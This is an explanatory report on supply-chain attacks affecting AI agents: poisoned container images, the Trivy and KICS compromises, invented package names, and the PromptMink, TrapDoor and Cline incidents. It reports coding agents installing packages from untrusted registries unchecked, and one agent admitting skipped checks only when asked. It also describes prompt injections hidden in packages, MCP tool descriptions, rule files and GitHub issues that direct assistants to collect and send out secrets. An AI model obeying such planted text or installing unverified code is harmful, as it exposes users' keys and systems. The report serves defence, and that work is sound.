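A base image supplies the system files and the Python interpreter that the rest of an agent runs on. An attacker who plants code there doesn't have to wait for a program to import a package.

### Inheritance through layers

An image consists of layers, each a set of file system changes with its own digest. A build that begins `FROM` a Python image keeps all of that image's layers and adds new ones on top. Later instructions can add files or hide old ones, but they don't change the layers underneath. A malicious file in the base image therefore ends up in the example agent's container, beneath the framework, litellm and the email server, unless a later instruction overwrites it.

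Many agents can share one base image. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, crawled 12.7 million repositories and used shared layers to work out which images build on which. Alpine had 11.8 billion downloads, and images built on it had about 71 billion more. These totals cover many years, so they are a poor guide to how many systems run Alpine today. The number of images is a firmer measure. One vulnerability in zlib, a compression library, was present in 23,013 images, and at least 1,129,391 others inherited it from them. A backdoor in zlib would spread the same way. Popular images were no safer than obscure ones, since downloads and the number of known flaws were almost uncorrelated.

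### When a tag moves

Suppose an attacker steals a credential for the repository that holds the example agent's base image. At 22:00 UTC the attacker pushes a malicious image and points the tag used in the company's Dockerfile to it. The running container keeps the image it started from. At 11:00 the next morning, the nightly build pulls the malicious image through that tag and installs Node.js, the framework and litellm on top of it. The tests pass because the malicious image does everything the real one did. The Dockerfile hasn't changed, so the only trace is an unfamiliar digest in the build log.

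When the rebuilt container starts, the malicious code can reach the model key, the mailbox token and the customer orders. If the publisher notices and restores the tag at noon, the next night's build is clean, and the company may never learn that it ran a poisoned image for a day.

Now suppose the Dockerfile names the digest. The attacker cannot produce a different image with the same digest, so the 11:00 build gets the old base. This protects only the base. The build still installs the newest litellm, and the container still fetches its email server with `npx` when it starts. *Uncontained Danger* (Tsoukaladelis, Perdisci and Nikiforakis, 2025) calls such links remote dependencies and describes each one as an opportunity for attackers. Like a lockfile, a digest can also preserve a mistake if the company copied it while the tag pointed at the malicious image.

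Attackers don't always need to steal the publisher's credential. Lechner's *Docker Hub Security Advisory* (2026) disclosed a flaw in how Docker Hub converted personal accounts into organisations. An attacker could open an account, create an access token and convert the account while naming someone else as the owner. According to SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse*, Docker Hub then reassigned the token to that person without their consent, so the attacker might have been able to push images to the victim's repositories. Docker fixed the flaw within four hours of a report on 30 September 2026 and found no sign of exploitation.

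### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks images and code for known flaws. Many build pipelines run it through a GitHub Action, a ready-made build step that the pipeline fetches from another project's repository. The pipeline identifies the Action by tag or commit hash, and whoever controls the repository can move the tag to a different commit.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation and took a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials. In its GitHub advisory, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), Aqua wrote that the replacement "was not atomic", meaning that it had not revoked all the old credentials at once. The work took a few days, and Aqua says an attacker with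 a token that still worked may have used it to read the new secrets as they were installed, though it has not confirmed this. Docker later advised revoking all credentials before issuing any replacements, which presumably means halting releases in the meantime.

On 19 March the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action` to malicious code (Aqua's post also gives the number as 75). They did the same to all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, an Action that installs the scanner. They also triggered Trivy's release process to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4, as a program and as container images.

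| Component | Malicious period (UTC), according to Aqua | Who escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, program and images | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 | Users of 0.69.3 or earlier, or of an image digest |
| `trivy-action` | 19 March, 17:43, to 20 March, 05:40 | Users of tag 0.35.0, or of a safe commit from after 9 April 2025 |
| `setup-trivy` | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 | Users of a safe commit |
| Images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43, to 23 March, 01:40 | Users of an image digest |

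Each malicious commit contained the Action's newest code with one file altered, but copied the author, date and message of the commit its tag had previously pointed to. Someone reading the history would have seen a familiar entry from 2021 or 2022. The forged commits lacked GitHub's signature and were dated years earlier than the commit they were based on, but an ordinary pipeline checks neither the signature nor the dates before it runs the code.

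GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers moved the tags and then published them as immutable releases, which locked in the malicious contents. After deleting those tags, Aqua could not reuse their names and had to publish replacements with a `v` in front. In its advisory, Aqua says 0.35.0 was not poisoned because it had turned on immutable releases before publishing that version. In a blog post, it adds that the tag already pointed to the commit the attackers were using as a template, so moving it might have drawn attention.

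Pipelines that pinned `trivy-action` to a commit hash mostly escaped. But if the hash dated from before 9 April 2025, the pipeline got a safe copy of `trivy-action` that then fetched the poisoned `setup-trivy` by its tag. Pinning an action to a hash doesn't pin the other actions it depends on.

The malware ran before the real scan, which then finished as usual, so the build looked normal. On GitHub's build machines it read the job's secrets from memory, and on companies' own machines it searched more than 50 locations for cloud credentials, SSH keys, registry logins and other secrets. It sent the data to an address that misspelt Aqua's name. If that failed and a suitable token was available, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the encrypted data there. The stolen credentials included LiteLLM's publishing token. The CVE record for the compromise, OSV's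 *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), also lists two versions of `telnyx`, a Python package for telephone services, so the damage probably spread beyond LiteLLM.

Aqua's timeline lists the attack as contained at about 20:38 on 19 March, but the `trivy-action` tags remained malicious for another nine hours. On 22 March the attackers used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials to push images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Docker Hub, with no matching releases on GitHub. Burckhardt (2026), of the security company Socket, found the `latest` tag pointing to 0.69.6 that day.

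Aqua's periods are probably too short for people who used `latest`. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) records that the attackers pointed `latest` at malicious content again at 03:26 on 20 March, after Aqua's first cleanup. Docker treats any pull of that tag between 18:24 on 19 March and 01:36 on 23 March as suspect. A company that pulled `latest` on 21 March falls outside Aqua's periods but inside Docker's, and would be wise to replace its credentials.

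### Scanners as privileged components

A scanner has to read everything it checks, and it often runs in the same pipeline that builds and publishes the software. Docker warned that a few common ways of running Trivy also connect the container to Docker's control socket, which lets a program control Docker on the host machine. This amounts to root access, so a company that ran a poisoned Trivy image this way has to treat the entire host as compromised.

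A second vulnerability scanner would have helped little, because scanners compare the software in an image with lists of known flaws, and the attackers had not exploited a flaw in Trivy's code. They had published through Aqua's account, so their uploads to Docker Hub looked like Aqua's normal activity. Aqua's paid product was unaffected because it takes in open-source releases late and only after a security review.

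A month later attackers used the same method on KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx that looks for mistakes in infrastructure configuration. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), the attackers logged in with valid Checkmarx credentials on 22 April, overwrote five existing tags and added two. The poisoned scanner worked normally but also sent the attackers a copy of each report. Configuration files often contain passwords, and the scan reports repeat them, so there was little need to search for passwords separately.

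Docker caught the malicious Checkmarx image within about half an hour. The new tag had no matching release from Checkmarx, and the image's build record named a source repository that was one day old. Comparing packages with their public source exposed the poisoned LiteLLM releases, and the same check works for images if someone does it. The malicious Trivy images of 22 March also had no matching release, but they stayed up for about ten hours.

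### Backdoored images that stay online

Publishers removed the Trivy and KICS images quickly, but the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, lasted much longer. A developer using the name Jia Tan spent two years earning trust in the project before hiding it there. Researchers discovered the backdoor in March 2024, after Debian, Fedora and openSUSE had distributed infected packages.

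Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor in August 2025. Docker offers no way to look up an image's descendants, so Binarly searched for images built on those 12 and found more than 35 infected images in all. These included one for running GitHub build jobs and several containing OpenCV, a computer-vision library. Four of the derived images were still the newest version under their tags. The true number of infected images is probably higher, because Binarly checked only a hand-picked list of repositories, traced descendants for only one generation and left out Fedora and openSUSE.

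Debian's maintainers declined to remove the images, saying people should use current ones. Binarly partly agreed. Most of the Debian images have the date 11 March 2024 in their tags and come from development versions, which few people would choose for a working service. Exploiting the backdoor also requires the attacker's private key and a network connection to a container that runs an SSH server, and the example agent has no reason to run one. This backdoor poses little danger to agents, but one that is easier to exploit could survive in the same way.

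GitHub disabled two Actions in May 2026 after a worm infected them. A'râbi (2026) reports in *Docker Security Dispatch — Issue 7* that both were available again in September with their malicious tags intact, so any pipeline that still referenced those tags could run the malware again.

### Outdated images and exposed keys

Malicious images seem to be far rarer than neglected ones, although the evidence is thin. Kapelinski and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 42 malicious images among 2.2 million. The six scanners they used looked for flaws, bad settings and secrets, so their results don't give a newer count of malicious images.

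Known critical flaws are common in container images. Kapelinski and colleagues found at least one in 93.4 per cent of the 52,895 images they scanned. IT-Online's *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Kaspersky found critical flaws in 64 of 100 images. Kaspersky also found that only one image in ten was fully up to date. The two studies used different samples and tools, and only 2.7 per cent of the distinct flaws reported by Kapelinski's three vulnerability scanners appeared in the results of all three. Both studies covered images of every kind, so the rates for AI images may be different.

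Counts of leaked secrets need even more care. One of the six scanners flagged secrets in 76.9 per cent of images, but when Kapelinski and colleagues checked 1,100 of its hits by hand, only three looked like working credentials. Most of the others were checksums or test data.

Model keys do leak in large numbers, however. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, scanned images uploaded in November 2025 and found exposed keys in 10,456 of them. Almost 4,000 of the keys were for AI models. Morag works for Flare, which sells scanning for leaked secrets. The report's claim that 75 per cent of developers failed to cancel a leaked key looks doubtful, because its body says only that about 25 per cent removed the key from the image within two days and that most of those did not cancel it. Morag also found ten npm access keys, three linked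 to companies with widely downloaded packages.

MCP servers make such leaks more likely. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 88 per cent needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens. It also cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. If a developer copies the whole project folder into an image, the image will include any such file in that folder.

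Attackers can find keys published in container images within seconds. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who put decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic into 300 copies of a web server image. In the first round of 100 images, bots tried every Amazon key within 15 minutes, and half of them within 51 seconds. The bots downloaded only the layers likely to hold secrets and never ran the images. The OpenAI keys were used for a few test calls, and after several quiet weeks someone emptied the account in a day. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect thieves had sold the keys in the meantime.

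### What a container protects

Malicious code in the example agent's base image can read the keys and the order folder inside the container and send them out over the internet. The container mainly protects what is outside it, so the code normally cannot open files on the host or read the memory of programs in other containers.

Moving keys from environment variables to mounted files does little to protect them. *InferD* (2026) describes malware, disguised as the launch settings of a local MCP server, that attackers sent to decoy AI servers. The malware read the environment of every process it could see, starting with those running LiteLLM, and searched the folders where containers usually receive secrets. It recognised about two dozen kinds of key by their format, whatever the variable was called. It then requested a token from the cloud provider's identity service and used it to search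 the company's central store of secrets, which is outside the container.

Container isolation can also fail. According to IT-Online's report on the Kaspersky scan, an intruder may reach neighbouring containers or try to escape to the host, and root rights inside the container make this easier. Kapelinski and colleagues found that 79.1 per cent of images set no user other than root. If the container is connected to Docker's control socket, the intruder does not need to escape.

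Deleting a poisoned container stops the malware, but the stolen keys still work from any computer until someone revokes them. What a thief can do with the keys depends on the permissions the company gave them. In the second round of the Stony Brook experiment, some of the model keys had restricted permissions. Bots found those keys, but nobody used them to run a model.

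## Packages aimed at AI coding agents

A developer who types an install command may notice a misspelt package name or an unfamiliar address before running it. A coding agent setting up a project reads the documentation, works out the command and runs it with the developer's permissions, often without asking anyone to check it first.

### When an agent runs the installation

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, hid attacks in the setup files of ordinary-looking Python projects and told coding agents to install the dependencies. They tested nine combinations of agent program and model, covering Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Codex.

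The agents were much better at spotting a wrong name than a wrong source. They corrected obvious misspellings such as `tranformers` in nearly every run, though some pairings accepted `azurecore` in place of the real `azure-core`. When the documentation directed them to an untrusted registry, almost all of them installed from it. Many legitimate projects also tell users to add a second registry, so an instruction to add a malicious one doesn't look unusual.

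Changing the agent program while keeping the model could reverse the result. In one test with an untrusted registry on the user's own machine, the model caught it in all 10 runs with one program and in 9 of 30 with another. When the registry was external, the model caught it in none of 10 runs with the first program and in all 10 with the second. A company therefore can't rely on the model's reputation alone to judge how safely its coding agent installs packages.

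None of the four programs automatically checks a package's name, source or version before installing it. They leave that to the model or the user. The models often had the information needed to flag a bad package. One agent installed `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular `tqdm`, then listed the checks it had skipped when the researchers asked whether it had verified the package. Security instructions in the prompt helped, but only against the kind of attack they mentioned.

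Agents also choose package versions, and old versions are more likely to have known flaws. *YUL* (2026), which proposes a check on the versions agents write down, reports that Claude Opus declared an already outdated dependency in 29 per cent of runs and DeepSeek in 39 per cent.

### Invented package names

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails, and the agent sees the error and tries something else. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error. Security researchers call registering these names slopsquatting. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

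*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) is the best-known measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it tested models from 2023 and 2024. Across 576,000 code samples from 16 models, 19.7 per cent of the recommended packages did not exist. When the researchers repeated prompts ten times, 43 per cent of the invented names came up every time, so an attacker could predict them. Open-source models raised the overall rate, averaging 21.7 per cent against 5.2 per cent for commercial models.

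In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Responses with an invented package | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
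| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

The open-weight DeepSeek model now matches the commercial models, which have barely improved since 2024. GPT-5.4-mini ranks last in the first column and first in the second, mostly because it declined to answer nearly a third of the prompts.

People still quote the higher figures of 4.6 to 6.1 per cent from earlier versions of Churilov's paper. Those figures include some correct code that was miscounted as invented packages, because a Python module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, the `opencv-python` package contains the module `cv2`.

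All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from four AI companies, but the registries block some of the names. For instance, four of the 16 npm names are in the Ember project's scope, where outsiders can't publish.

Few people seem to have tried to exploit invented package names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered within about six months. One of the 25 packages carried malware, which npm removed, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names on 30 April. Those names were registered no more often than the rest, but the sample was so small that it could only have revealed a rise to about 10 per cent or more. More worryingly, at least 23 names the models suggested had once hosted malware, though attackers may have chosen some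 of them as likely typing errors rather than to target models.

Churilov tested models answering a single question without tools. An agent that can search the registry should invent fewer names, but a search confirms only that a package exists, which is also true of an attacker's package. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore adds a second check that judges a package by its name and registry data. The small models tested in the paper, which run on a developer's own computer, invented packages in 0 to 10 per cent of routine tasks and 40 to 73 per cent of prompts written to provoke the error.

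The same trick works with code repositories. A user may tell an agent to clone a repository by its short name, but its GitHub address also includes the owner, which the model has to supply. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models gave the wrong owner for 92 per cent of recently trending repositories, many of them presumably too new to be in the training data. An attacker can register some of the wrong addresses and put instructions for the agent there. SecurityWeek reports that error rates in the same research peaked at 85 per cent for requests to clone a repository and 100 per cent for requests to install a skill.

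Documentation can also lead agents to names nobody owns. Some websites publish an `llms.txt` file to guide AI models to their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers found unclaimed references in these files on 120 domains.

### react-codeshift

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found 237 GitHub repositories with instructions to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that had never existed. The name blends those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to a single October 2025 commit that added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of those skills contained the invented name.

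There were fewer independent mistakes than repositories. About a hundred of the repositories were forks that kept the file in its original place, and one user had copied it into more than 30 projects. None of the repositories was popular. Still, nobody who copied the file seems to have checked whether the package existed.

Eriksen registered the name on 14 January and published a harmless placeholder. It got about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and scanners fetch everything. Such downloads usually stop after that, but this package kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concluded that agents were following the skills. That is plausible, but a download by an agent looks the same in the counts as one by a person who pasted in the command, and the counts cover only five days after the first.

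### PromptMink

An attacker can write documentation that makes a real package look like the right choice, rather than wait for a model to invent a package name. ReversingLabs, a malware analysis company, attributes one such campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, and named the malware PromptMink. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

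The attackers used two layers of packages. Bait packages such as `@solana-launchpad/sdk` offered working functions for cryptocurrency developers and contained no malware. They listed many popular dependencies and one or two malicious ones, which stole files likely to hold passwords and wallet keys. When npm removed the malicious `@hash-validator/v2` on 7 October 2025, the attackers released identical code as `@validate-sdk/v2` the same day and updated the bait packages to depend on it. The bait packages kept their reputation throughout. Later versions of the malware also copied whole projects and installed the attackers' own SSH keys so they could log in again.

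Language models helped write the malware. The attackers left one model's question in a README file, asking whether it should disguise the README too.

Pezo suspects that the polished documentation targeted coding agents, which search for a package that fits the task and can't easily judge its reputation. Unlike with a human victim, attackers can also test their approach in advance by giving a task to the same model their victims use and rewriting the documentation until the model recommends their package.

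The evidence that this happened is weaker than the headline suggests. On 28 February 2026, a commit listing Claude Opus as co-author added the bait package to `openpaw-graveyard`, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. If the co-author line is genuine, Claude worked on the change that brought in the malware. That doesn't show that Claude chose the package, because the developer may have asked for it by name. Only a record of the session could show whether they did.

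A co-author line is also just text that anyone can type. Rizzo, in *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, found that attackers in the same North Korean network had attributed malicious commits to real developers who had no part in them. Nothing suggests that anyone forged the Claude commit, but the co-author line alone is weak evidence that Claude helped write it.

A post by a bot called Zora is somewhat better evidence about agents' choice of packages, though it is only one bot's account of its own reasons. In January, Zora wrote on Moltbook, a website where agents post, that it had used `@solana-launchpad/sdk` because the package had a function it needed.

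Pezo also writes that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but gives no figures for either group. Rizzo's findings suggest that there were many human victims, or at least a lot of effort to reach them. By May, more than 45 GitHub repositories contained PromptMink packages. Many posed as trading bots, and accounts on X promoted some of them. Anyone who cloned one of these repositories and installed its dependencies got the malware, even if no model had recommended it.

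### Instructions inside packages

A package can also carry text for an agent already on the machine. On 24 May 2026 the security company Socket disclosed TrapDoor, a campaign of 34 malicious packages in 384 versions across npm, PyPI and the Rust registry Crates.io. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that the attackers hid instructions in the packages to make assistants such as Claude and Cursor run what looked like a routine security scan. The scan would find secrets on the developer's machine and send them out.

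The packages also contained ordinary malware that stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, so the attackers didn't depend on the assistants. Socket's technology chief described a mixture of working components and half-built ideas for extracting data. It is unknown whether any assistant obeyed the hidden text.

The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes an earlier npm worm found in 19 packages, some with names like `claud-code` that imitated AI tools. The worm added its own MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools with hidden instructions for the model to read the user's keys and collect them in a folder for later theft.

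Malware already on the machine can read those files without an assistant. One likely reason to involve one is disguise, because a coding assistant opens files all day and security software may ignore it. Another is persistence. The Hacker News relayed advice to remove the packages, replace tokens and review several project files, but a user who did only that would leave a planted MCP server in the assistant's settings. Whether the trick works also depends on the model, and Shaikh and Montaruli's tests suggest that the newest Claude models would usually refuse.

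Attackers could also change which package an agent picks. Many projects include a rule file with standing instructions for coding agents. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack that alters this file so that the agent imports a package such as `numpy_hl` instead of the widely used `numpy`. The malicious package needs no hidden text, and a reviewer would have to spot the change in a file that looks like a style guide.

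### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up an automated build job in which Claude read and sorted each new issue on their GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. An outsider could therefore get Claude to run code on Cline's build machine by putting instructions in an issue. The job had few permissions of its own, but it shared stored files with the nightly release job, which held the publishing credentials.

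The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February (*Clinejection*, on his blog, adnanthekhan). Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), someone then deleted the wrong npm token, and the page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

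On 10 February a stranger emailed Khan claiming to hold valid Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything. On 17 February someone used a token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent program whose skill registry attackers had flooded that month.

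Cline called the payload benign, and OpenClaw is legitimate software. But whoever held the token could have installed anything, and users got a second agent they hadn't asked for.

The attacker probably came in through the issue-sorting agent, though nobody has proved it. Khan calls it the most obvious path and found suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that an account named `glthub-actions`, with an "l" in place of the "i", opened and closed a series of test issues over a period that ended on 31 January, the day the failures began.

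Rizwan concluded that letting a model that reads outsiders' text run shell commands in a build pipeline is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

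## Software bills of materials: contents and accuracy

After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, a company first has to find out whether it installed the malicious version. Many companies can't tell, because another package may have installed it as a dependency. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's components and their relationships. If the list is accurate, the company can find a package with one search.

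### What an SBOM records

An entry for a package should give its name, producer and exact version, a hash of the file, and at least one identifier that a program can look up in a vulnerability database. A separate part of the document records which components depend on which.

The two dominant formats for software bills of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX, which have similar core features. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard, while CycloneDX comes from the software security non-profit OWASP and is a standard of the industry body Ecma. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) write in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that organisations tend to prefer SPDX for checking licences and tracing where software came from, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automated pipelines.

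Suppose the example company's nightly build ran at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026, and pip installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, one of the two malicious versions. A CycloneDX SBOM of the finished image might include the lines below. The framework's name and the shortened hash are invented.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.5",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-03-24T11:06:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "post-build" }]
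  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8",
    "author": "BerriAI",
    "name": "litellm",
    "version": "1.82.8",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4be1...07c9" }],
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8"
  }],
  "dependencies": [{
    "ref": "pkg:pypi/example-agent-framework@2.4.0",
    "dependsOn": ["pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8"]
  }]
}
```

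The last part shows that the framework brought in litellm. Nothing in the fragment looks wrong. The `author` field names BerriAI, LiteLLM's developer, but the attackers uploaded this file.

Checking the hash would not have exposed the malicious LiteLLM file either, because the file came from PyPI and its hash would have matched the one there. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) proposes comparing each hash in an SBOM with the one PyPI holds, which can reveal a doctored SBOM or a file altered after it left PyPI. The officially recognised Python generator made this comparison impossible at the time because it recorded no hashes.

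### Four lists for one agent

An SBOM generator can work from a project's declared requirements, a lockfile, the installed environment or the finished image. For the example agent, each method gives a different list.

| Source of the list | Agent framework | litellm | Node.js and system libraries | Email MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared requirements | Name only | Missing | Missing | Missing |
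| Python lockfile | Exact version | Version chosen when the lockfile was made | Missing | Missing |
| Installed Python environment | Exact version | 1.82.8 | Missing | Missing |
| Finished image | Exact version | 1.82.8 | Listed | Missing |

The company's requirements name only the framework, so a generator that reads them would not list litellm. A lockfile would include it, but the company has none. If it made one but the build still ran a plain `pip install`, the packages in the container could differ from those in the lockfile.

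`pip freeze` prints the exact version of every package in a Python environment, but on a machine with LiteLLM 1.82.8 it would also trigger the malware's startup hook. Reading the package records in a stored image avoids this because nothing in the image has to run.

None of the four lists includes the email server, which `npx` downloads when the container starts. Only a list taken from the running container would show it. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US and German cybersecurity agencies distinguish six types of SBOM by the stage at which they are made, from design to runtime. Two correct SBOMs of the same agent can therefore differ if they were made at different stages.

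A version range shows only which versions pip was allowed to install. If a framework requires `litellm>=1.80`, pip would have installed a clean version on 23 March, a malicious one during the attack on 24 March, and a clean one again after PyPI removed the malicious files.

Some generators try to fill this gap by working out the versions themselves. cdxgen, OWASP's generator, has an option that installs a project's packages into a fresh environment and runs `pip freeze` there. This shows what pip would choose at the time of the run, so a run in April would have reported a clean version of LiteLLM for a build that installed the malicious one in March. A run during the attack could have infected the machine making the SBOM. *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) suggests building the generator into pip, which already has the details of what it installs.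 A record made during the real installation would avoid both problems.

### Error rates on Python projects

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested four generators against 200 popular Python projects. They installed each project's dependencies into a fresh environment and used `pip freeze` to get the true list. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored six generators on up to 100 Python projects. In the table, "found" is the share of the true packages that the generator listed, and "version right" covers only the packages it found.

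| Generator | Found, Bhuiyan and colleagues | Version right, Bhuiyan and colleagues | Found, Wang and colleagues | Version right, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's SBOM export | 57.3% | 21.6% | 58.5% | 64.3% |
| Microsoft's sbom-tool | 66.4% | 69.8% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 31.0% | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 27.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| cdxgen | Not tested | Not tested | 43.0% | 15.3% |
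| ORT | Not tested | Not tested | 16.9% | 6.0% |

GitHub's export and Microsoft's tool rank in opposite order on version accuracy in the two studies because the studies define a correct version differently. For 74.4 per cent of the dependencies that Wang and colleagues checked, the project declared no exact version, and they accepted only a blank as correct. GitHub's export leaves such versions blank, while Microsoft's tool fills one in. Bhuiyan and colleagues wanted the version that pip installed, so they counted a blank as an error. A company looking for a malicious release needs the installed version, so Wang and colleagues' scores are less useful for this purpose.

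Even by that measure, the best result is poor. Microsoft's tool found about two-thirds of the packages and gave the right version for about 70 per cent of those, so it got both the package and the version right for a little under half of the total. The same rough calculation gives about 12 per cent for GitHub's export. The generators also listed many packages that were not installed. More than half of the entries from Microsoft's tool and 87 per cent of those from Syft had no match in the true list. Some of these may be packages that developers use only for testing, which an ordinary installation would skip.

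GitHub's errors come largely from the projects themselves. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python entries that lacked a version and found that the requirements file gave no version for 62 per cent of them. GitHub's export also lists transitive dependencies only if the parent package has a version. If the example company's requirements list only the framework, without a version, the export would omit litellm.

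The generators seldom agree with one another. Wang and colleagues found that two generators agreed, on average, on about 10 per cent of Python packages in October 2024 and about 8 per cent a year later. A generator's 2025 version agreed with its own 2024 version on an average of 47 per cent of Python packages, ranging from 9 per cent for ORT to 90 per cent for GitHub's export, both in CycloneDX format. A company that updates its generator could therefore see much of its inventory change, depending on the generator, even though its agent is the same.

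Lockfiles remove most of this disagreement. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested Syft and Trivy on lockfiles from 65 Python projects. Both generators listed all 1,997 dependencies with the right versions and added nothing else. However, the test also used the lockfiles as the ground truth, so it shows that the generators can read a lockfile, not that the lockfile matches what a machine installed.

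Zhou and colleagues found lockfiles in only 23 of their 243 Python projects, and could create one automatically for only 42 of the other 220. They used a single tool, Poetry, and think that others would handle many of the failures. Even when a project has a lockfile, SBOM generators can miss packages. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) found that they miss packages fetched from a web address when the lockfile comes from another tool, Pipenv, because it leaves out the versions of those packages.

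*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that Trivy and Syft produce an empty SBOM for JavaScript and Rust projects without a lockfile. Someone who receives an empty SBOM cannot easily tell whether the program has no dependencies or the tool failed to list them.

### Copied code, bundled libraries and late downloads

Most generators look for packages, so they tend to miss code that arrived some other way. Reichmann and colleagues wrote small packages, included them in test programs in various ways and ran five generators on the programs, in 45 tests across six languages. No generator detected a source file copied into the project, and none listed the system's C library when a program called it. They also missed most code loaded at run time, apart from some Java and Go cases. On Python, Syft and Trivy passed only the test with an exact version number, because by default they do not try to infer versions.

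Part of the problem is that there is no agreed definition of a component. Reichmann and colleagues read German guidance as including code that a program loads while running, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as excluding it. They propose counting any outside code that can run as part of the product. That would cover the scripts in a skill but probably not its written instructions, which bills of materials for AI systems try to record.

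Some Python packages contain compiled libraries from other projects. The `igraph` package, for example, includes a copy of libxml2, a library for reading XML files, taken from a Red Hat Linux package. When `igraph` is installed on Debian, Debian's security updates do not update that copy. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages bundle such libraries, but 28 per cent of PyPI depends on those packages directly or indirectly.

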